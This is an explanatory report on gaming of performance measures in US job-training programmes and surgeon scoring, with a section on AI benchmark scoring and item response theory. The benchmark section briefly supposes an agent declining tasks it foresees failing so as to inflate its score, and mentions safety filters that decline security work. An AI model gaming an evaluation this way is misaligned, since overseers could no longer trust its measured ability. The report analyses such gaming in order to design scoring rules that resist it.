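States compared each agency's results, mainly its trainees' employment and earnings, with a target. An agency that met its targets received extra money, about 7% of its budget on average and as much as 60% in some states. One that did badly risked sanctions. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, explain that a state could hold every agency to the national target, adjust it with the Department of Labor's regression model, or devise its own method. Most used the department's model, which set the target for employment as

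target = baseline − (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

where each s is the share of an agency's trainees with some disadvantage and each w is the allowance for it. A further term covered the local job market. The department estimated the allowances from the results of earlier trainees and updated them every two years.

Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, list the allowances the model made for disadvantaged enrollees. In 1992–93 the baseline target was 86%. The model subtracted 18.4 points for people who had dropped out of high school, 11.1 for people unemployed for 15 weeks or more, and 7.4 for people with little work history. An agency that enrolled only people with all three disadvantages would have had a target of 49.1%. Actual targets in 1993 ranged from 37% to 74%.

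The target is the average of the trainees' personal targets. Suppose four people apply, and three of them, Q, R and S, have all three disadvantages. R also has a cousin who is hiring, and S has poor health that nobody has recorded.

| Applicant | Real chance of a job | Gain against a fixed target of 60% | Gain against the adjusted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, no disadvantages | 86% | +26 points | 0 |
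| Q | 49% | −11 points | 0 |
| R | 65% | +5 points | +16 points |
| S | 35% | −25 points | −14 points |

Under a fixed target, the agency gains by enrolling P and loses by enrolling Q. The adjustment removes that difference. The agency now gains most by enrolling R, much as a Medicare Advantage insurer gains most from the cheaper patients in a disease category. It still has a reason to turn S away.

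### Whom the agencies enrolled

Trainees were more employable than the eligible population. Kathryn Anderson and colleagues estimated from Tennessee data for 1987 that enrolling eligible people at random would have cut the job placement rate from 70.7% to 61.6%. But agencies did not cause all of that difference, because many eligible people had steady low-paid jobs and no reason to apply, and many of the least educated did not know that the programme existed.

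Caseworkers at one agency, in Corpus Christi, Texas, selected in the opposite direction. Data on everyone who applied showed that they favoured applicants with poor earnings prospects. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, attribute this to the caseworkers' wish to help the neediest, and warn against generalising from one agency.

The adjustment may also have reduced selection. Courty and colleagues tested whether agencies responded to it, using records of 682,515 adults who left the programme between 1993 and 1998. The department changed the allowances three times in that period. The researchers grouped trainees by combinations of recorded features, such as black women who had dropped out of high school, with an average of 291 groups per agency. They checked whether a group's share of an agency's trainees grew when the group's allowance rose relative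 to other groups' allowances. A single agency had almost no influence over the changes, because the department estimated the allowances from national data.

When a group's allowance rose by 13 points (one standard deviation) relative to the others, agencies increased its share of trainees by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average share of only about 0.3%. The group's employment rate fell by about 2 points. Agencies had apparently been enrolling the most employable members of each group, and a larger allowance led them to take the next most employable. The published version, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), draws the same two conclusions.

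The size of the response is much less certain. By the draft's calculation, raising the allowance for women by 13 points would raise their share of trainees by 14.7 percentage points, but that allowance was never more than 7.2 points. The allowance for dropouts fell from 18.4 points in 1992–93 to 6.6 in 1998–99. A rough calculation from the draft's estimate suggests that this should have cut their share of trainees by five or six percentage points, but it fell only from 21.1% to 20.5%. Something else may have pushed their share up. The effect on enrolment was also smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people on welfare, about 40% of the adults. Changes in the separate allowances for the earnings target had no clear effect on who enrolled.

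Courty and colleagues also argue that selection within groups matters much less than selection between them, because 2 points is small beside the 43-point standard deviation in employment rates across groups. But a quarter of the groups had an employment rate of 0% and at least half had 100%, so many probably contained only one or two people. If every group had one member, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 47 points. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much selection remained after the adjustment.

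Selection within groups may also shrink the allowance. If agencies enrol only people like R, the people they enrol with these three disadvantages will find work 65% of the time, and the next regression will allow 21 points for them instead of 37. An agency that then enrols Q will fall 16 points short on that person. Burt Barnow and Jill Constantine had noticed allowances shrinking in the 1980s, and suggested that agencies were learning to select on characteristics the model left out. Their explanation fits the fall in the allowance for dropouts, but the allowance for disabled people rose from 8.3 to 9.6 points. The department also kept changing the list of disadvantages, which moved points between overlapping categories.

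### Choosing the day that counts

Agencies could also raise their scores by choosing when to count a trainee. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe an important early measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially finished. Agencies had some freedom to set that day, so they could wait until a trainee found work.

Suppose an agency must reach a target of 60% to earn an award, and 55 of the 100 people who have completed its courses have jobs. If it leaves the files of ten jobless trainees open until next year, its rate becomes 55 out of 90, or 61%, and it earns the award. If only 30 had jobs, the agency would have no realistic hope of an award this year. It would do better to close the files of all its jobless trainees now, so that they don't count against it next year.

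Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined whether strategic reporting of this kind was just an accounting trick or took staff time and other resources away from useful work. They found that it harmed the programme's true goal. Adjusting for difficulty does not prevent it, because the adjustment depends on who the trainees are, and an agency can delay reporting one trainee longer than another with an identical record.

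Agencies could also manipulate the start date. Some helped people look for work without enrolling them, then enrolled those who found a job and counted them as successes. In a trial of the programme, researchers interviewed people whom 12 agencies had accepted but never enrolled, and 53% had received some service. Those who failed to find work would not have counted in the agencies' results. In 1992 the department ruled that agencies had to count anyone who received a substantive service.

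The department had already replaced the employment rate on the final day with the rate 13 weeks later, which is harder to improve by picking a convenient date. Courty and Marschke describe the programme's history as a cycle in which the department sets a measure, agencies learn how to game it, and the department revises it. They think designers can't avoid this cycle, because local managers know their own operations better than anyone in Washington.

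### Results compared with a randomised trial

The Act aimed to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without the training. Estimating that gain is slow and expensive, so the department used trainees' results as a substitute. A randomised trial at 16 of the agencies took seven years and cost over $21 million.

For the trial, researchers randomly divided people whom the agencies had accepted into a group that could use the programme and a control group that was barred from it for 18 months. They did this between 1987 and 1989, then surveyed both groups about 18 months after the division and part of the sample again at about 30 months. Heckman and colleagues sorted the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping groups by age, education, race, welfare receipt and other features. They used the trial to estimate the effect of training on each group, then checked whether the groups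 that scored well on the official measures had also gained more from it.

The table gives the difference in earnings gain that went with a higher score.

| Higher score on the official measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving, $1 higher | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| Share in work on leaving, 10 points higher | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
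| Share in work 13 weeks later, 10 points higher | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

For example, women in groups with higher wages on leaving the programme tended to have gained less from it. None of these figures is statistically significant at the 5% level. Heckman and colleagues also looked at weekly earnings after 13 weeks and at effects on employment, making 32 relationships in total. Twenty were negative, 15 of them among women, and the only significant one was negative. They conclude that the official measures have essentially no correlation with long-term benefit.

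The trial was too small to rule out a modest positive relationship, since the estimated effect for each group has a wide margin of error. The groups were also types of trainee, not agencies, and the scores were not adjusted for difficulty. Other studies come closer to testing adjusted scores. Barnow found in 2000 that regression-adjusted earnings and hours of work were at best weakly related to the effects measured in the same trial. In a 2001 study of Job Corps, a residential programme for young people, John Burghardt and Peter Schochet compared centres that had ranked in the top third for three years running with centres ranked in the bottom third. They found no systematic difference in the effects of training.

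Of the seven studies that Barnow and Smith review, only one clearly found that short-term results predicted long-term effects, and it covered a programme that gave similar people similar training. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) later analysed the JTPA trial in two ways and again found that short-term results did not predict long-term effects.

### Why a fair score can miss the benefit

An adjusted target, like any expected outcome, estimates how trainees would do with an average provider, not how they would do without any training.

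| | Agency G | Agency H |
|---|---|---|
| Would have found work without training | 55 | 20 |
| Expected to find work at an average agency | 60 | 35 |
| Found work | 62 | 33 |
| Result against the adjusted target | +2 | −2 |
| Extra people in work because of the training | 7 | 13 |

The score is fair, because H does slightly worse with its trainees than an average agency would. But H puts almost twice as many extra people into work as G, since training makes more difference to people with poor prospects in this example. A government that moved money from H to G because of these scores would probably get fewer people into work. If training had no effect anywhere, the model would still produce targets, and about half the agencies would beat them.

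Short-term results can also make good training look bad. Someone who does well on a course may go on to further study, which lowers their earnings for a year or two and raises them later. In such cases, having a job 13 weeks after the course is a worse sign for later earnings than not having one.

Heckman and colleagues found that selection probably wasted little money in JTPA. Assuming that training did not change people's earnings rank, they estimated that women gained a similar amount from about the 20th to the 90th percentile. Women below the 20th percentile had no earnings with or without the programme. Among men, those who already had a job when they joined gained most over 18 months, so selecting them might even have been efficient. But women on welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months while other women gained nothing measurable, so selecting against welfare recipients would be wasteful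 as well as unfair. Such differences between groups were rare and often changed between 18 and 30 months. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the case against selection has to rest on fairness. Selection is a much milder problem here than in heart surgery, where a refused patient may die.

### From negotiated targets back to a formula

When the Workforce Investment Act replaced JTPA in 2000, the department dropped the regression model and negotiated targets with the states instead. A group of practitioners had advised it to keep the model. Officials wanted to show that the new programme was different, and states had complained about the burden of collecting data.

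Selection then seems to have worsened. A 2002 department study reported that, in the states its Chicago office had surveyed, agencies were registering people at half the JTPA rate. Start-up problems may explain part of this, but the study also found agencies reluctant to register people who might harm their results. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) quote a congressional watchdog's finding that targets "may be the driving factor" in who received services. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of similar agencies with and without adjustment, but it is what one would expect if adjustment had been limiting selection.

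Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, used complexity weights. The government paid private providers mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into work and keeping them there, and paid more for groups it considered harder to help. The nine groups were based largely on the benefit a person claimed. Providers could not refuse the people job centres sent them, but they could give some much more help than others.

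Koning and Heinrich (2013) note that payment by results in welfare services has sometimes raised measured performance but has often caused distortions too. Evaluators of the Work Programme reported that providers concentrated on people who were nearly ready for work and neglected others. Eleanor Carter and Adam Whitworth found that job prospects varied widely within each payment group, so providers could still gain by favouring people like R. They concluded that the groups were more likely to encourage this neglect than to prevent it, and that groups based on a statistical model would predict prospects better. Their analysis measures the incentive, but the evidence that providers acted on it comes mostly from interviews.

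The United States returned to statistical adjustment with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. When federal officials negotiate each state's targets, they use a regression that predicts outcomes from trainees' characteristics and economic conditions. After the year ends, they rerun the model with the people the state actually served and move the target by the change in the prediction. For example, if a state agrees to a target of 70%, and the model's prediction falls from 72% to 68% because the state enrolled more disadvantaged people, the target falls to 66%.

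This gives states much the same protection as the JTPA formula did, and the same reason to look for people like R. There seems to be no published test of whether the new targets affect who gets enrolled. Researchers could repeat Courty and colleagues' method whenever the model's estimates change, if the records cover enough people in each group.

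## AI benchmarks: weighting tasks by difficulty when every system takes the same test

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare AI systems. Job training agencies could choose whom to enrol, and heart surgeons could refuse patients who looked likely to die. A benchmark designer can prevent this kind of selection by giving every system the same tasks and marking any unanswered task as a failure. Surgeons can't be tested this way because two surgeons can't operate on the same patient. Difficulty weights therefore matter much less in a benchmark, and most of the remaining gaming happens outside the test.

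### A benchmark that no system can pick from

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 250 computer security tasks. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each task, the agent receives a real open-source program in which the researchers have inserted weaknesses, but it is not told what or where they are. The agent passes if its repair blocks the researchers' attacks and the program still works. Every agent attempted every task four times.

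Some companies' safety filters decline security work, and the benchmark counts a declined request as a failure. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, also counts unattempted tasks as failures. Suppose an agent can solve 150 of 250 tasks and can foresee 50 of its 100 failures. If the designers left declined tasks out of the calculation, it could decline those 50 and score 150 out of 200, or 75%. Under the actual rule, it scores 60% whether or not it declines them. However, the rule also makes an agent with a strict safety filter look less skilled than it is.

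### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models, first developed for human exams, that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. An ability one point above the difficulty gives 73%, and one point below gives 27%.

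Suppose that two systems take the same four tasks, and each solves two.

| Task | Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 0 | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 88% | Solved | Failed |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | Solved | Failed |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | Failed | Solved |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | Failed | Solved |

The best estimate of a system's ability is the value at which its chances of solving each task, under the model, add up to the number of tasks it solved. At ability 0 the four chances add up to 2, and each system solved two tasks, so both get an ability of 0. Y gets no extra credit for solving the two hardest tasks. Under the model, Y's pattern of results is about 400 times less likely than X's, which might prompt someone to check the records but doesn't change the estimate. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives this reliance on the total alone as one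 reason for the Rasch model's special status.

Difficulty changes the result only when systems take different tests. A system that took only tasks 1 and 2 and solved one would get an ability of −1.5, while one that took only tasks 3 and 4 and solved one would get 1.5. This adjustment works like using expected deaths to allow for a surgeon's very sick patients, and it can be gamed in the same way. If X could drop task 4, which it failed, its ability would rise from 0 to 0.24, even though the model's difficulty for task 4 is exactly right.

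Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to their results and got the same ranking as the plain pass rates, because every agent had attempted every task equally often. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.1%, and the next three agents were within three points of it. But the Rasch model also put tasks and agents on one scale. On a task of median difficulty, it predicts a 77% chance of success for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. It puts 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, so that agent would probably fail them more often than not.

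A two-parameter model can separate X from Y. It gives each task a second number, its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two systems with the same accuracy can then get different abilities. If task 4 has a discrimination of 2 and the others 1, Y's ability is 1.45 and X's is 0.14. If the easiest task has the discrimination of 2 instead, X's ability is higher, at −0.14 compared with −1.45 for Y. The model gives extra credit for solving tasks that separate strong systems from weak ones, whether those tasks are easy or hard.

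The choice between the two models seems to matter little for rankings on a long test. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted both to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted the data better, but their ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995.

### Difficulty estimated from the systems being scored

Hospital and school models predict difficulty from facts about the case, such as age or earlier test scores. Item response theory estimates difficulty from which systems solved the task, so the estimate can change when the set of systems changes, even if the task stays the same. Suppose ten systems all have ability 0, but five come from a developer who trained them on the solution to one task. All five solve it, and so does one of the others. With six successes in ten, the task's estimated difficulty is −0.41. Without that developer's systems, there is one success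 in five, and the estimate is 1.39.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026) warn in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that difficulty estimates fitted to results can also reflect such familiarity, strict marking, and tasks that are impossible to complete. Results also provide little information about the hardest tasks. CWE-bench has 20 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved, so the data show that these tasks are hard but put no upper limit on their difficulty.

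Missing runs can also distort estimates of difficulty. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, the table of results for a single benchmark can be complete, but tables that combine benchmarks are often sparse because different systems took different tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) favours item response theory over simple averages for such data, based on simulations of four fields. In all four, the method put the tasks in the correct order of difficulty. The order is harder to recover if systems skip the tasks they would fail. Suppose 20 systems of ability 0 each have an even chance of solving a task, and ten solve it. If five of the ten failures are not recorded, the task appears to have ten successes in 15 attempts, and its estimated difficulty falls from 0 to −0.69.

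Faulty records can distort results as much as missing ones. Bulut could check 41 runs of SWE-bench Verified against the scores their developers had reported, and two had broken files. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including both runs would have made one of Bulut's main estimates, the variation due to particular pairings of a language model and its software, more than five times as large. The other 127 runs had no reported scores to check against.

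Several teams have studied how many systems it takes to estimate difficulty well.

- *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses results from 1,000 openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. However, the 1,000 models reduce to 50 combinations of family and size, so both halves contained close relatives.
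- Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used only 12 models for most of their 25 benchmarks, but chose them to range from very weak to strong. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the difficulties, with a correlation of at least 0.91 in the worst case. This shows that no single model dominates the estimates. It doesn't show that a different 12 would give the same answer.
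- Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions. They found that the methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable difficulties and rankings when the systems are few or their abilities are not normally distributed.

Bulut reports that in Jiang and colleagues' work, 30 test takers were too few to estimate the tasks' parameters well. In Bulut's own simulations, with 27 to 54 runs, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But those simulations drew abilities from normal distributions, and real AI systems may cluster into a strong group and a weak one.

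### Predicting difficulty without running the tasks

An estimate of difficulty based on the task itself would not depend on which systems were tested, and it would be cheaper. Running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Psychometrics*. They predicted the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem description, the correct solution, the tests and the surrounding code. On all four benchmarks they tried, their method predicted success on new tasks better than each agent's average success rate did.

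Ge and colleagues measured accuracy with the c-statistic, which here compares successful attempts with failed ones. Krsteski and Meyer show that this statistic can make a poor predictor look accurate. In their data from 17 benchmarks, difficulties fitted from actual results scored 0.937, but assigning the same difficulty to every task still scored 0.715, because some agents are better than others. Ge and colleagues' method did beat a baseline of that kind, so their features contain information about difficulty, but the c-statistic doesn't show how well the method ranks tasks by difficulty.

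Krsteski and Meyer compared the predicted order of tasks by difficulty with the fitted order. Their predictor's features included how uncertain language models were about each next word of written reasoning about the task. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, was 0.399 when the predictor had already seen other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 for a new benchmark. Using only the length of the task's text gave about 0.1. Predictions this weak may help a designer choose which tasks to try out, but as weights in a score they would miss most of the variation in difficulty.

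### Equal weights are also a choice

Even an unweighted average depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose two systems both solve 90% of easy tasks, but one solves 50% of hard tasks and the other 30%. On a benchmark with nine easy tasks for every hard one, they score 86% and 84%. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, they score 70% and 60%. Sun and colleagues found that in 10 of their 25 benchmarks, task difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to be evenly spread. They recommend an even spread only as a default when nobody knows which difficulties matter most.

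*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as an incentive. It adapts a 1991 model by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which an employer rewards a worker for several tasks using imperfect measures. Paying more for one task can draw effort away from the others. In the adapted version, the employer is a benchmark designer who announces a weight for each item, and the worker is an AI lab that decides how much to spend on different kinds of training. Results depend partly on luck, and the lab dislikes risk.

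With a single item, let w be the value to society of a better result, x its improvability (how far the result rises for a given reward), s the variance due to luck, and r the lab's dislike of risk. If the designer sets a weight v, the lab improves the result by xv. Society gains wxv, the lab's effort costs ½xv², and the risk costs the lab ½rsv². The total benefit, wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv², is greatest when

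v = wx / (x + rs)

Some invented numbers show what the formula does.

| Item | Value (w) | Improvability (x) | Risk (rs) | Best weight (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Less valuable | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Harder to improve | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| More affected by luck | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

For many items the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where w is now a list of values, v is a list of weights, M describes how training that improves one item also improves others, and Σ describes the luck. Neither version includes difficulty. A task that almost every system fails should get a high weight if progress on it would be valuable, and a lower one if progress takes a lot of effort and the results are noisy. If luck played no part, the best weight for each item would equal its value, however hard the item was to improve.

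Haupt and colleagues then estimated the three ingredients for OLMES, a collection of standard question sets that includes MMLU. To estimate value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with, and had a language model match the questions to types of work. When closer matches counted for more, only 6% of matches were to activities where workers welcomed both AI taking over and AI helping. For every mathematics question, at least one general-knowledge question scored higher on the workers' wishes.

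To measure improvability, the researchers compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the most efficient way to improve scores on half of the questions. Basic training on large amounts of text was the most efficient for only 14%, and those questions took a median of 29 times the resources to improve. Equal weights would therefore tend to encourage labs to work on whatever fine-tuning can improve. To measure luck, the researchers compared copies of another small model that differed only in their random starting point. Results varied most on sets such as HellaSwag, whose wrong answers were written to look plausible to weak models.

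This tests the theory's inputs but not its main prediction, because nobody changed a benchmark's weights and watched what labs did. Haupt and colleagues also did not calculate final weights, since that would require choosing a value for the lab's dislike of risk. They acknowledge that they surveyed only workers and that their models are far smaller than leading systems. A designer who used different values for w could reach quite different weights.

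### Gaming outside the test

Compulsory tasks stop a system from choosing what to attempt within a benchmark, but a lab can still choose which benchmarks to enter and which scores to publish. Haupt and colleagues' model has only one designer, and they leave this problem unresolved. Suppose a lab tests ten equally good versions of a system, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten will score about three points above their true level on average, which is as large as the gap between first and fourth place in CWE-bench. Difficulty weights would not correct this, because every version attempted every task. The remedy would have to apply to the lab, for example by requiring it to register each run in advance and publish all of them.

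Labs can also train a system on the test material, deliberately or by accident. Weighting gives a memorised answer the same credit as one the system worked out, so if a hard task counts three times as much as an easy one, memorising its solution adds three times as much to the score. If many systems have memorised the solution, the task will look easier than it is for a system that has not.

Item response theory can help detect leaks. *Item Response Theory* (2021), an overview of the method, notes that an exam question's estimated parameters may change if it is leaked. Krsteski and Meyer compared predicted and observed difficulty for two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had already audited. A task with evidence of leakage was easier than predicted, and one whose description left out necessary information was harder. Two known cases are a weak test of this method, and a task can also be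 easier than predicted because the prediction is poor.

Keeping tasks secret deals with memorisation more directly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks and kept 150 private. Across the 11 agents, scores on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 points, so a much larger gap for a later agent would suggest that it had memorised the public tasks. But the headline ranking uses all 250 tasks, so an agent that solved 67% of the private tasks and had memorised every public one would score about 80%. The private tasks are also not completely hidden, because an agent has to send the code it is working on to the company that runs its language model. That company never receives the correct repairs, but it could keep the code and train later models on it.

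## Proposed scoring rules that credit taking hard cases

Surgeons can refuse patients, whereas a benchmark designer can make every system attempt every task. A surgeon's score would therefore have to make hard patients worth accepting, which ordinary adjustment doesn't do. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of dying without an operation and a 35% chance with it, and the model correctly predicts 35%. Accepting the patient adds 0.35 to the surgeon's expected deaths and, on average, 0.35 to the actual deaths. The ratio moves slightly towards 1, so Surgeon B from the earlier examples would go from 0.857 to 0.862. Refusing the patient leaves the ratio unchanged, and the score doesn't include the 0.45 additional deaths that result on average.

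### Scoring the gain over no treatment

*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) compares three scores that a regulator could use to evaluate a provider who chooses whom to treat. As in the model of benchmark weights adapted from Holmström and Milgrom, one party sets a score and another responds to it, but here the provider responds by choosing patients.

Let Y be 1 if a patient survives and 0 if not, and let n be the number of patients treated. Let u(x) be the estimated chance that a patient with recorded features x would have survived without treatment, which is the counterfactual outcome. Adding up over the treated patients, the scores are

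average result = ΣY / n

average gain = Σ(Y − u(x)) / n

total gain = Σ(Y − u(x))

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 mild, 100 moderate and 100 severe cases. An operation lowers the survival rate from 99% to 98% in mild cases, but raises it from 80% to 95% in moderate cases and from 20% to 65% in severe cases like that of the patient above.

| Surgeon operates on | Average result | Average gain | Total gain (lives saved) |
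|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases only | 98% | −1 point | −1 |
| Severe cases only | 65% | +45 points | +45 |
| Moderate and severe cases | 80% | +30 points | +60 |
| Everyone | 86% | +20 points | +59 |

A surgeon scored on average result does best by operating only on the mild cases, who would be slightly better off without surgery. A surgeon scored on average gain does best by operating only on the severe cases. That does the most good per operation, but the moderate cases are turned away because each would pull the average down from 45 points. Only total gain is highest when the surgeon operates on everyone who would benefit and nobody else. Total gain also works if the surgeon has time for only 100 operations, since the severe cases earn the most credit.

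Wang and colleagues measure the harm from a score by its regret, the benefit that patients lose compared with the best possible choice of whom to treat. In this example, regret is 61 lives for average result, 15 for average gain and zero for total gain. They prove that total gain always has zero regret if u(x) is right on average for every kind of patient. The regret of average gain can't exceed the total benefit available, because the provider never treats anyone whom treatment harms. They also prove that the regret of average result, like that of any score that ignores untreated outcomes, has no upper limit if those outcomes can be arbitrarily bad.

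They describe New York's death rates as an example of scoring by average result, which is a little unfair, because New York adjusted its rates. An accurate adjustment would give an average surgeon a ratio of 1.00 in every row of the table, from the worst choice to the best.

Total gain also weakens two reasons for refusing patients that ordinary adjustment leaves in place. First, bad luck lowers a surgeon's score less. If the severe patient dies, the surgeon loses 0.20 of a life in credit, rather than the 0.65 lost when the death is measured against an expected risk of 35%. Second, a weak surgeon no longer gains by avoiding hard cases, because one who loses 50% of severe patients still earns an average of 0.30 for each of them.

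But a better surgeon nearby might lose only 35% of such patients. The weak surgeon should then refer the patient, but total gain gives no credit for doing so. Ordinary adjustment gives the right incentive here, because accepting the patient would worsen the weak surgeon's score by 0.15 on average. Total gain compares treatment with no treatment, but many patients refused by one doctor would be treated by another.

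### Horses and stroke patients

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two sets of medical records. One covered 300 horses with colic, a severe abdominal illness, and some of the horses had surgery. The other covered 7,264 patients in a large trial of stroke drugs, who received either aspirin alone or aspirin with a high dose of heparin, which prevents blood clots. The researchers fitted a model to each set, took its predictions as the true outcomes with and without treatment, and calculated which patients a provider would treat to get the best score.

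A horse scored 1 if it lived and −1 if it died, so a benefit of 0.148 means about seven more survivors per hundred horses. The stroke score runs from −4 to 3 and combines death, recovery and side effects.

| Score the provider maximises | Horses treated | Benefit per horse | Patients given heparin | Benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 19% | 0.000 | One patient | 0.000 |
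| Average gain | One horse | 0.008 | One patient | 0.000 |
| Total gain, all features recorded | 24% | 0.148 | 19% | 0.025 |
| Total gain, no features recorded | 62% | 0.100 | 48% | −0.049 |
| Total gain, only demographics recorded | 62% | 0.100 | 50% | −0.064 |

No vet or doctor responded to any of these scores, and total gain comes first by construction because the researchers assumed that the regulator knew the true untreated outcomes. The tests do show how far the other scores could reduce total gain. Scoring by average gain is nearly useless in practice, since the provider treats only the single horse or patient who gains most. The heparin result is less trustworthy than the horse result because the original trial found no clear benefit from the drug, so noise may account for some of the 1,360 patients whom the model predicted would benefit.

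In the last two rows, the regulator has poor information and the provider knows everything. The provider still maximises total gain, but now gives heparin to about half of the stroke patients, although fewer than one in five would benefit. Patients end up worse off than if none of them had received heparin.

### When the doctor knows more than the regulator

A regulator who has only some of a patient's features can estimate u(x) correctly on average and still be wrong about individuals. Suppose a group of patients look the same to the regulator, and 50% of them would survive without treatment. The doctor can see that half the group is robust, with an 80% chance of surviving untreated, and half is frail, with a 20% chance. Treatment would lower the robust patients' chance to 70% and raise the frail patients' chance to 40%. Measured against the regulator's 50%, the doctor gains 0.20 on average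 for treating a robust patient and loses 0.10 for treating a frail one. A doctor who follows the score therefore treats all the robust patients, whom treatment harms, and refuses all the frail ones, whom it would help.

Wang and colleagues prove that regret can't exceed 2γ, where γ is the average size of the gap between the regulator's estimate of the untreated outcome and the doctor's. They also prove that regret comes close to γ in some cases. Here γ is 0.30. If the doctor can treat everyone, a decision goes wrong only when the gap for that patient is larger than the effect of the treatment. The rule is therefore safest for treatments with large effects, and for illnesses where the records include most of what a doctor can see.

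Adding adjusters doesn't always reduce regret. On the stroke data, regret was 0.074 with no adjusters and rose to 0.089 with adjustment for demographics. An invented example with four groups of equal size shows how this can happen.

| Patient | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Regulator's estimate, no adjusters | Regulator's estimate, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
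| Young, robust | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| Young, frail | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Old, robust | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Old, frail | 10% | 5% | 50% | 30% |

The doctor earns credit for a patient whose survival with treatment exceeds the regulator's estimate. With no adjusters, the doctor treats both young groups and neither old group, which is the right choice. After adjustment for age, the doctor refuses the young frail patients, whom treatment would help, and treats the old robust ones, whom it harms. The average error in the regulator's estimates is 20 points in both columns, but adjusting for age spreads the error from patients whose treatment it doesn't affect to patients whose treatment it does.

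This is more a reason to be wary of adjusting for only some factors than a reason not to adjust at all. When Wang and colleagues added the stroke features one at a time, starting with the most important, regret fell sharply before they had added half of them. They think this casts doubt on official US kidney transplant figures that adjust for age alone.

### Untreated outcomes, volume and rankings

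The proposal depends on knowing what happens to people without treatment. A regulator can get this from trials or from records of similar people who went untreated. The regulator needs only the untreated outcomes, so an old trial of a different treatment may be enough. For many operations, though, the untreated people are those whom surgeons refused, and they differ from the others. Suppose surgeons refuse the frailest of the patients who look alike on paper. Without surgery, 90% of the refused patients might die, while the true rate for the whole group would be 80%. A regulator who used the 90% figure would give every operation 0.10 too much credit, so a surgeon would gain by performing operations that did nothing. Surgeons could even shift the estimate by choosing whom to refuse.

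With total gain, any such error grows with the number of operations. If the estimate of untreated survival is too low, the surgeon's best response is to operate on more people, as the stroke results show. The score also ignores cost, so an operation that saves one patient in a thousand still adds to it. Wang and colleagues assume that the records supplying the features in u(x) are true, but a surgeon who recorded ten patients as having an 80% risk of dying untreated, when their risk was 50%, would gain as much credit as by saving three lives.

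Total gain is also a poor way to rank hospitals, because large hospitals have larger totals. In the next table, Hospital J has better outcomes than Hospital K for both kinds of patient.

| | Hospital J | Hospital K |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate cases, and gain from treatment | 90, +16 points | 100, +15 points |
| Severe cases, and gain from treatment | 10, +50 points | 400, +45 points |
| Total gain | 19.4 lives | 195 lives |
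| Gain per patient if half were moderate and half severe | +33 points | +30 points |

The last row shows Wang and colleagues' solution. They divide each hospital's score by the size of its eligible population and weight the patients so that every hospital has the same weighted mix. Refusing someone who would benefit lowers the score, because that person stays in the denominator. They prove that this incentive holds under any positive weights, because a patient who adds to the score without weights still adds to it with them.

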